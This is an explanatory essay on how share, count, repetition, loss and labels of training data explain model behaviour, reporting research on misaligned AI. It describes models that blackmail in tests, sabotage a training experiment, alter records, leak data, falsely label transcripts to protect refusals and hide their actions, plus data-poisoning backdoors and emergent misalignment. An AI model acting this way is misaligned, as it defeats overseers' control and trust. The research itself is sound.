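The filtered model supports a claim about nearly all text about AI. The filter removed every document that contained a term such as "large language models" or "OpenAI", the name of a fictional machine such as HAL 9000, or both a mention of an intelligent machine and a negative word. These documents made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data and included a report on a public discussion of military ethics and an article that praises AI for diagnosing cancer before warning about its misuse.

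Villains in fiction may have contributed to the fall from 45 to 31 per cent, but this experiment can't separate their influence from that of news reports and technical papers. Tice and colleagues also replaced the filtered documents with repeats of others, so the removal wasn't the only change to the training data.

Removing text about AI did not improve every result either. On questions about Machiavellianism and similar traits, the filtered base model scored worse than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had probably learned little about how an AI is supposed to behave, so its answers were closer to chance.

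The best evidence on the effect of how text portrays AI comes from comparing the two models that received extra text. The extra documents were similar in amount and covered the same situations in the same formats. They differed mainly in whether the AI behaved well. The model given documents about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 51 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the other model. On the held-out questions, the figures were 40 and 6 per cent. "Tone" describes this difference only loosely. The documents about well-behaved AIs often describe the AI considering the harmful action and explain why it chose otherwise, so a filter for gloomy text might well remove them.

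Both comparisons mix fiction with other formats, so neither isolates the effect of fiction. Tice and colleagues tested fiction alone in a side experiment, but only with virtuous characters. One set was out-of-copyright novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being known only by an invented symbol.

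Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents, although the rewritten novels alone came to about 880 million tokens. The difference may not be due to fiction itself, since much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, while the targeted documents closely resembled the test questions.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from only 14 million tokens of stories, with far more capable models. So "positive fiction about AI" is too coarse a variable to predict an effect by itself. Neither team added or removed fiction about villainous AIs while keeping other text about AI the same, so the claim that made the headlines remains a plausible guess.

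### When misaligned text does lasting harm

Tice and colleagues then gave their models the same post-training, about two million sample conversations followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses. They also made versions that received the misaligned text only near the end of base training. Some got it during *midtraining*, the last stage of base training, which uses higher-quality text, and others in a short extra stage after that.

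| When the model received the misaligned text | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never (unfiltered model) | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| Only in midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
| Only in the extra stage | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

After post-training, the model trained on the most misaligned text did better than the unfiltered model, including on the held-out questions, where it gave misaligned answers 19 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the unfiltered model. Yet models given about a tenth as much misaligned text, added late in training, ended up clearly worse than the unfiltered one. Before post-training, the late additions had also pushed the rate of misaligned answers well above 50 per cent, which guessing can't explain. Ranking the models only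 by how much misaligned text they received would therefore give the wrong order.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct, as another team found with toxic text. This may not be the whole explanation, because the misalignment rate of the model that received misaligned text throughout had already dropped substantially at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and with the share of misaligned text unchanged. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this drop.

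Models are trained on science fiction from the internet throughout pretraining, so the second row of the table is the nearest match to it. That row doesn't rule out science fiction as a cause, because the unfiltered model had already been trained on the ordinary amount. Filtering out text about AI still helped a little after post-training, with a rate of 31 per cent instead of 35.

The benefit of aligned text lasted regardless of when the model received it. After post-training, the rate was 13 per cent for the model that received it throughout, 24 per cent for the one that received it only during midtraining and 15 per cent for the one that received it only in the extra stage.

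It is less clear how well this benefit survives different kinds of later training. The models kept roughly the same rates through about 730 million tokens of harmless fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made all four main models misaligned, including the one with aligned text. Tice and colleagues did not test the reinforcement learning for reasoning that large developers now use. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on this kind of training. In one study, the effects of documents about a model's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

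### What a blackmail score leaves out

In all these experiments, "misalignment" means a score on particular tests, and that score is also a coarse-grained variable. An average of 22 per cent across three tests could mean 22 per cent on each, or 66 per cent on one and zero on the others. The blackmail test also had a purpose besides measurement. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

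According to Kutasov and colleagues, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, never resorting to blackmail. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on scenarios much like the test. But it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Two models can therefore have nearly the same blackmail rate and behave very differently elsewhere.

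Two months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four other kinds of failure in newer models. The scenarios were again fictional:

- An AI company has the model work on a training experiment to which it has objected. Some models interfere without permission.
- A company founder asks the model to help hide a suspicious payment from investors. Some models alter the company's records.
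- An AI company publishes a misleading safety result and tells the model to drop its objections. Some models leak confidential information.
- The model has to label whether another AI followed its instructions. Some models give a false label when they learn that the true one would help to train refusals away.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in the original test | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
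| Interferes with the experiment | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Alters company records | 2 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leaks confidential information | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Gives a false label | – | 62% | 83% | 82% |

These models have the same blackmail score, but they differ on every other measure, and their ranking changes from row to row. For example, Opus 4.7 interfered with the experiment least often but leaked information most often. The Claude models told the team what they had done, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11 of them.

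Small differences in the table mean little, because a count of 2 in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 30 per cent. Lynch and colleagues also developed the scenarios by trial and error against particular models, so the results aren't a ranking of the models by safety.

The labelling experiment gives the best evidence about causes, because the researchers held the transcripts fixed and changed only the stated use of the labels. In each transcript, an AI refuses on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that "non-compliant" labels would be used to discourage such refusals, it wrongly labelled 74 per cent of the transcripts compliant. When it was told that "compliant" labels would be used this way instead, it wrongly labelled only 3 per cent compliant.

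Models acted to avoid a shutdown in the blackmail test, but to protect refusals they considered right in the labelling test. Training that encourages ethical reasoning might therefore reduce blackmail without making a model more honest about labels, but Lynch and colleagues did not test this.

The blackmail rate of zero also depends on whether the model represents the scenario as a test. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Better training data may explain why a model refrains from blackmail when it can recognise a scenario as a test, without showing what it would do if it took the scenario to be real.

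## Which summary of training to use: share, count, repetition or loss

Suppose a developer trains two language models on mixtures of encyclopedia articles and web text, one on 232 million tokens and the other on 3.74 billion. The encyclopedia contains 117 million tokens and supplies 15 per cent of each mixture.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of encyclopedia text | 15% | 15% |
| Amount of encyclopedia text | 35 million tokens | 561 million tokens |
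| Passes through the encyclopedia | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Each source made up the same share of both models' training data, but the second model trained on sixteen times as much encyclopedia text. It went through every article almost five times, while the first never reached most of them. Training loss is another summary, which measures how badly the model predicts text rather than what it was trained on. Researchers can find out which summary explains a given behaviour by changing one while holding another fixed.

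### A count that held while the share fell

Anyone can publish text on the web, so somebody could plant harmful documents there to give future models a hidden behaviour. Researchers call this *poisoning*. Earlier studies described the threat as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. By this measure, large models look safer because they train on more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, which very few people could plant.

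Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share or the number of harmful documents matters. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 harmful documents at random points in training. They ran each of these 24 settings with three random *seeds*, which fix the chance elements of training, for a total of 72 models.

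The hidden behaviour was to produce nonsense after a particular phrase and normal text otherwise. The attack counted as a success if the phrase raised the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed at every size.

| | 100 documents | 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
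| 600 million weights, 12 billion tokens | 0.0014% of tokens, fails | 0.0035% of tokens, works |
| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | 0.00006% of tokens, fails | 0.00016% of tokens, works |

The share can't explain this pattern, because a share of 0.0014 per cent failed in the small model while a share about one-ninth as big worked in the large model. The number of harmful documents correctly predicts the outcome in all four cases, so it is the more proportional cause. Over the range tested, the amount of clean text is also nearly conditionally irrelevant once that number is fixed.

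The results may also have been similar because two opposing effects cancelled. Model size and dataset size grew together, so greater dilution might have weakened the effect of the harmful documents while greater model size strengthened it, since larger models tend to learn more from each example. The runs on half and double the usual data are some evidence against this, because they varied the clean text fourfold without changing the model and the results were still similar. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and varied the harmful share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. At any point in training, success depended mainly on how many harmful documents the model had processed so far.

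Three seeds per setting is a small number, but of the 72 models, 48 received 250 or 500 documents and none of those was resistant. If 6 per cent of such models were resistant, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none among 48.

### Where the count gives out

A model in training processes a batch of texts, adjusts its weights once, and goes on to the next batch. When Souly and colleagues packed the harmful documents more densely into batches, it took more documents to produce the behaviour. They suspect that the number of adjustments matters as well as the number of documents. A hundred documents contribute to ten adjustments if they are spread over ten batches, but to only two if they are packed into two.

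The size of each adjustment also matters. In one fine-tuning experiment, researchers cut the learning rate, which sets that size, to a sixteenth, and the number of examples needed for an 80 per cent success rate rose from 20 to 90.

Even the amount of clean data has a slight effect in fine-tuning. For one model, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of harmful examples in it. By this formula, a success rate of 80 per cent takes about 30 examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The required share falls from 3 per cent to 0.034 per cent, while the required number barely moves. They warn that other formulas could fit equally well, so the exact figures mean little.

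Later training makes a much bigger difference. Several ways of mixing in the harmful documents gave almost perfect success rates at first, but the rates fell at different speeds when training continued on clean text alone. Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by fine-tuning two affected models on examples of the correct behaviour. In one, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the hidden behaviour, and in the other the training nearly eliminated it. So the count explains whether a model has acquired the behaviour by the end of a given training stage, but not whether the finished assistant will have it.

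Explaining a different outcome can also call for a different summary. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) relates the corrupted share of a model's pretraining data to how much worse the model predicts ordinary text, measured as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. A share is a plausible choice because corrupted text replaces useful text throughout training. But it isn't sufficient, because sensitivity to corruption also changes with model size and with how far training has progressed.

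### When clean examples strengthen the effect

Every model that Souly and colleagues pretrained was trained on plenty of clean text. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a hidden behaviour can depend on clean data. They fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every request for a list mentioned the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists from the ordinary model, requested with other names or none. After training on the combined set, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

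More training doesn't account for this. The model still never answered in German when it trained on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps. With twenty times as many of these lists, it answered in German at most 4 per cent of the time.

The share of lists that came from the German-instructed copy predicts the rate of German answers no better than the count does. In datasets of exactly 30,000 lists, the rate was zero when none of the lists came from that copy, 59 per cent when 30 per cent did, and zero again when all did. The same share could also produce a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one.

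The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is about contrast. In the original 5,000 examples, the name and the number task always occur together, so training can link the German tendency to either, and it favours the task. The added examples contain the task without the tendency, which leaves only the name. In their simplified model, the strength of the effect is

1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

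Here p is the number of marked examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the marked ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c have illustrative values of 50 and 1,500. With 5,000 marked examples and no clean ones, the strength is 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions reduced the German answers to zero, which agrees with the last calculation.

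If n is very large, the last term nearly disappears and the strength depends almost entirely on p. This may be why the count did so well in pretraining, where clean text of a similar kind is always abundant. But the formula can't explain how a second language model learned the tendency from about 50,000 marked examples and no clean ones.

### Shares that sum to one

A developer can add 250 documents to a training set without changing the other documents. But raising one share of the training set lowers at least one other, because shares sum to one. Raising a share is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to medium.

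The best-known formula for choosing shares shows the problem clearly. In *Data Mixing Laws* (2025), Ye and colleagues predicted a model's loss on one kind of text from the shares r₁, r₂ and so on of every kind in the mixture:

loss = c + k × exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂ + … )

They fitted the constants to small training runs and used the result to predict the loss for untried mixtures. In an example with invented numbers, a mixture contains web text, code and books. For the loss on code, c = 1, k = 2, and t is −0.2 for web text, −2 for code and −0.5 for books.

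| How the share of books changes | Web, code, books | Predicted loss on code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting mixture | 70%, 20%, 10% | 2.11 |
| Books replace web text | 60%, 20%, 20% | 2.08 |
| Books replace web text and code in proportion | 62%, 18%, 20% | 2.12 |
| Books replace code | 70%, 10%, 20% | 2.29 |

Doubling the share of books can thus improve the model's predictions of code or make them worse. The formula contains no effect of books alone. Adding the same number to every t multiplies the exponential by a constant, because the shares sum to one. Dividing k by that constant leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. Experiments can therefore determine only the differences between the t's, which describe what happens when one kind of text replaces another.

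Statisticians have dealt with this problem since the 1950s in work on recipes and chemical products, whose ingredients also have to add up to a whole. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, apply their methods to training data. In the simplest version, which Henry Scheffé introduced in 1958, the predicted loss is a weighted sum of the shares. A second version adds a term for every pair of sources:

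loss = Σ bᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

A negative bᵢⱼ means that mixing two sources gives a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses. For example, suppose a model trained only on web text has a loss of 3.0, one trained only on patents has a loss of 3.4, and bᵢⱼ is −1.2. An equal mixture has a loss of 3.2 − 1.2 × 0.25 = 2.9, which is lower than either source gives alone. The loss is lowest, at 2.87, when patents make up one-third of the mixture, and adding more patents beyond that raises it.

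Mao and Du fitted this kind of equation to public data from RegMix, an earlier method for choosing mixtures. The data cover 512 tiny models, each trained on a billion tokens from a different mixture of 17 kinds of text. The full equation has 17 single terms and 136 pairwise terms, so they used a technique that sets the weaker ones to zero. Several kinds of text that looked poor on their own became useful in combination, especially with web text. Whether patents are good training data, for example, may therefore depend on the rest of the mixture.

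They also simulated choosing the test mixtures better, and could still rank mixtures properly with about a quarter fewer runs. However, this evidence comes from one corpus.

### Which documents stand behind the share

Two developers may both use 20 per cent mathematics but draw it from very different documents. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, treat the available documents as a background condition that can alter the effect of a share. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-weight model 512 times on mixtures of coding, mathematics, factual knowledge, safety and instruction-following examples. For each run, they drew a pool of candidate examples and measured features such as its difficulty and writing style. They then chose the mixture independently of the pool, so that the pool's quality could not confound the mixture's effect.

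Their model predicts a test score as

score ≈ g(pool) + Σ θᵢ(pool) × log(shareᵢ)

The first term is the score expected from the pool anyway, and each θ is the effect of one kind of text in that pool. Because the shares enter as logarithms, an increase from 5 to 10 per cent counts the same as one from 20 to 40. The shares must sum to one, so these estimates are more useful for comparing whole mixtures than for isolating the effect of one kind of text.

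On a dataset of 400,000 examples, the small model averaged 33.4 over six benchmark scores with the mixture that Tang and colleagues chose this way. It averaged 30.5 with equal shares and 26.8 with RegMix, which does not account for the pool. However, two of the six scores account for the whole advantage over RegMix, and RegMix did better on two of the others. A different set of benchmarks could therefore have favoured a different mixture.

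### The same share with more repetition

Good text is scarce. As training runs grow, a fixed share of a small source means more and more passes through the same documents, as in the encyclopedia example at the start. If a run of T tokens gives a share h to a source that contains n tokens, the number of passes is

T × h / n

According to Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), up to about four passes over the same text are as good as new text, and each further pass helps less. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repetition Mismatch* that this declining benefit is a main reason why mixtures chosen in small experiments often do worse than expected in large ones. They note that none of the published methods they know of, including Ye and colleagues' formula, takes repetition as an input.

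The numbers in the first table come from their study. They combined 117 million tokens of high-quality Wikipedia articles with web text and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on other Wikipedia articles. For a model with 1.17 billion weights, the best mixture in the full run of 3.74 billion tokens was 15 per cent Wikipedia. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture was 100 per cent Wikipedia, which is 85 percentage points too high for the full run. Training on Wikipedia alone takes two passes through the articles in the shorter run and would take 32 in the full run.

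Their remedy is to shrink the source along with the run. With a sixteenth of the articles and a sixteenth of the tokens, the number of passes is

(T/16 × h) / (n/16) = T × h / n

which is the same as in the full run. A single short run of this kind came within 10 percentage points of the best mixture. When they used biomedical abstracts instead of Wikipedia, the error fell from 70 points to 15.

The usual method can catch up if developers try runs of several lengths and extrapolate the trend. For the largest model, using two lengths reduced the method's error to 9 points, and using four reduced it to about 1. But the runs at four lengths used 94 per cent as many tokens as the full run, while the single short run used about 6 per cent.

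Keeping the number of passes fixed didn't help the smallest model, which had 30 million weights. Its best mixture involved about 24 passes through Wikipedia, compared with about five for the two largest models. A sixteenth of the articles gave it too little distinct text to learn from. A description of a training set should therefore include repetition as well as the share, not instead of it. Zhou and colleagues ran most settings only once, on small models. They judged the mixtures only by loss on the scarce kind of text, so the best mixture for Wikipedia may not be best for anything else.

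### Training loss as a one-number summary

All these summaries describe what goes into training, whereas the *pretraining loss* measures how well the model has learned to predict its text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If p is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The model's loss is the average over all tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average.

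Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, argued that a model's loss predicts its abilities, whatever the model's size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. When they plotted task scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model with long training did as well as a large one with short training if they had the same loss.

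A developer can't set the loss directly and has to change something else, such as the size of the model or the amount of text. The abilities of a model with a given loss could easily have depended on which of these was changed. Du and colleagues found that a bigger model and more text lead to about the same abilities when they reach the same loss.

On four of the harder tasks, including school mathematics problems and a large set of exam questions, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. After that, scores rose as loss fell. Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow are called *emergent*, and Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining them by loss instead of model size.

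The result has an important condition, which is that the data, the way of dividing text into tokens and the design of the network all stayed the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, changed these one at a time and compared more than 6,000 saved stages of training. For each set-up they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to test questions, and the points followed a curve of the form

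test loss = K × (general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach. Changing the size of the model or the training settings hardly moved this curve. Replacing the network with one of a very different design, Mamba instead of Llama, moved it only slightly. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted it a little.

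Loss is thus a good substitute for model size and training length, but a poor one for training data. Explanations that cite training data compare models trained on different text, and these models can have the same loss but different abilities.

One reason is that the loss is an average. Suppose half the test text is code and half is prose. A model with a loss of 1 on code and 3 on prose has the same average as a model with a loss of 2 on both, but it is probably better at programming. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) criticizes the standard loss for giving every token equal importance, and reports that models trained with equal computing power on different data perform differently on later tasks.

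Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call the link between loss and ability the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and rely on it to compare network designs on fixed data. Abilities are still hard to forecast, and they cite a finding that as little as 39 per cent of tasks improve reliably as models grow. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar problem in models trained on descriptions of molecules. Their loss fell steadily with more data and bigger models, but in some settings it didn't predict how well they did on later tasks.

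### Equal loss, different abilities

Even with the same data, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text. Because they had generated the text from known rules, they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 in one case. They trained one model normally and another with an extra objective designed to worsen its later performance without raising its loss. They also considered a lookup table that just stores the correct probabilities.

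| | Pretraining loss | Score on task A | Score on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

Both tasks were about the hidden grammar of the sentences. The lookup table has the lowest loss but the worst task scores, because it predicts each word perfectly without representing the grammar in a form that a simple classifier can use.

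Liu and colleagues also found that loss and ability can separate without sabotage. Normal models kept improving at later tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The result for larger models seems to contradict Du and colleagues, but the two studies cover different conditions. On the artificial text, the models had come close to the lowest possible loss, so their losses could hardly differ. Liu and colleagues say that reaching this point with real text was too expensive at the time.

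They suggest a second summary, *flatness*, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. On a third task, the sabotaged model scored 50.2 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent for the normal model, and was more than twice as far from flat. Flatness also tracked performance when they varied the size of the model or the length of training.

### When the average describes no actual model

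Most studies of this kind train one or a few models per setting and report the average. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 80 to 250 models per setting with different random seeds, and often found that the results fell into two groups with few in between.

In one experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The examples fit both the correct English rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and an incorrect rule, which is to move the first one. Only longer sentences, such as those with a clause inside the subject, show which rule a model has learned. The researchers varied how much of the other training text favoured the correct rule. When 10 per cent of it did, the average score on these longer sentences jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent. But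 some individual models scored zero, while others scored between 80 and 100 per cent.

Model size also affected the split. With 90 per cent favourable text, three-layer models all scored around 70 per cent, while most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and a few scored zero. If 56 out of 80 models scored 100 per cent and 24 scored zero, their average would also be 70 per cent. An average of 70 per cent can therefore mean that every model applies the rule inconsistently, or that most have learned it and the rest have learned the other rule.

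Zhao and colleagues found the same kind of split in a pretrained language model with 0.5 billion weights. To imitate separate training runs with less compute, they randomly reset its last layers 80 times and trained each version further on news mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When 5 per cent of the text was exam questions, most runs scored near zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format. At 10 per cent, one group of runs stayed near zero while another scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 runs reached about that level.

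In these experiments, the share of exam questions in the training text mainly affected the probability that a run would succeed. A developer who trained only one model at each share might see a sudden jump somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent and mistake it for a threshold. A share of 10 per cent helps to explain why some of the 80 runs at that share succeeded, but not why a particular run failed, since the successful runs had the same share. Training loss would not have distinguished the failed runs from the successful ones either, because it formed a single smooth cluster across all 80.

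## When the description of the data misses what the model learned from it

People sort training data with labels such as "code", "toxic" or "harmless", and the count or share of each kind of document depends on how they apply those labels. The labels are coarse-grained variables too. If texts with the same label have different effects on a model, the label explains the model's behaviour badly.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

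In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a press release about the version of the study published in *Nature*, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

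They also made two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gives the same insecure answers, but the user has asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither dataset made models broadly misaligned.

So the label "insecure code" covers data with different effects. Changing the request changes the result of fine-tuning even when the code stays the same, so conditional irrelevance fails and "fine-tune on insecure code" is an ambiguous manipulation. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because a well-meaning assistant would also write flawed code for a teacher who asked for it, so only unrequested flaws imply bad intentions.

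The label is also too narrow. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of wrong advice caused misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

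"Harm that the user didn't ask for" would cover both the code and the advice, but it doesn't cover every case either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers harmed nobody, yet the model became somewhat misaligned, which didn't happen when the answers expressed popular tastes.

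In *Position* (2026), Gupta, Nutter and colleagues report that 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of coherent answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on each of two harmless datasets. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent after fine-tuning on deliberately bad code. A rate of 4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that malicious content was responsible, unless a similar harmless dataset gives a much lower rate. Betley and colleagues' rate of 20 per cent is stronger evidence because they had such controls.

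Wang and colleagues looked for a better variable inside the model using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations into a large number of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. One of its 2.1 million features, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

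They propose that the model learned to represent such characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice strengthens these representations because they make bad answers more likely. If this is right, the datasets share the kind of character who would have written them, and labeling the datasets by subject would leave this out.

But one feature doesn't explain all of the models' behavior. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate can hide such differences, as the blackmail scores also showed.

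### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. With a mix of insecure and secure code, misalignment appeared once 75 per cent of the examples were insecure. With a mix of subtly wrong and correct health advice, it appeared at 25 per cent. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still zero.

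Other studies have not established a single threshold. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) found that wrong financial, health and legal advice caused noticeable misalignment only when it made up more than 75 per cent of the data. But they also warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10 per cent, so the study is hard to rely on.

The effect of a given share of insecure code may also depend on the rest of the dataset. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. They then asked the usual test questions both unchanged and with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of text in Python.

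| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

How the share of insecure code in a dataset affects the model's behaviour depends on how closely the question resembles the bad examples. A dataset with 90 per cent insecure code seems almost harmless when the model is asked only plain questions, but even 20 per cent causes a lot of misalignment when the questions use the Python format. On some individual questions, the rate of misaligned answers fell as the share of insecure code rose.

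This is probably because all the bad examples in this mixture involve code, so the model can learn to misbehave only when code is involved. Dubiński and colleagues tested the same idea with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry, as were 8.7 per cent of its answers to a question about being bored on a fishing trip.

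This also changes how to interpret the original control. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. But when the researchers worded the questions like a teacher's request for class materials, an average of 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code, and was only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. So for GPT-4.1, the stated purpose had more effect on where misalignment appeared than on whether it existed.

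Mixing unrelated conversation into the training data doesn't always hide misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that misalignment from bad financial, medical and sports advice persisted in such mixtures, and that the kind of advice affected the misalignment far more than the mixing did. One possible reason is that many test questions ask for advice, so they resemble the bad examples.

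### The same examples under a different instruction

Tan and colleagues added an instruction before each example in a dataset without changing the requests or responses. In their simplest experiment, the responses were correct solutions to maths problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples without the instruction learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. They call adding such an instruction *inoculation prompting*.

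Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every example also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and from the unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

The content of the instruction matters. For insecure code, an instruction describing an assistant whose code often contains a subtle error worked well. A placebo with similar wording, whose only content was that users often ask for code, did not.

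Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising. When a model chooses between two responses, a training step changes the balance between them in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave to the response in the example. If the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.02 without the instruction, the push towards Spanish is 0.98. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1, so training pushes the model much less towards speaking Spanish in general.

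Wichers and colleagues found support for this in a small test, reported in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They could predict an instruction's effect during training from how strongly it brought out a trait before training.

What counts as surprising depends on the model's earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention a language. The same method worked less well for a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals. A description of the examples alone therefore can't predict their effect, which also depends on the instruction and what the model already associates with it.

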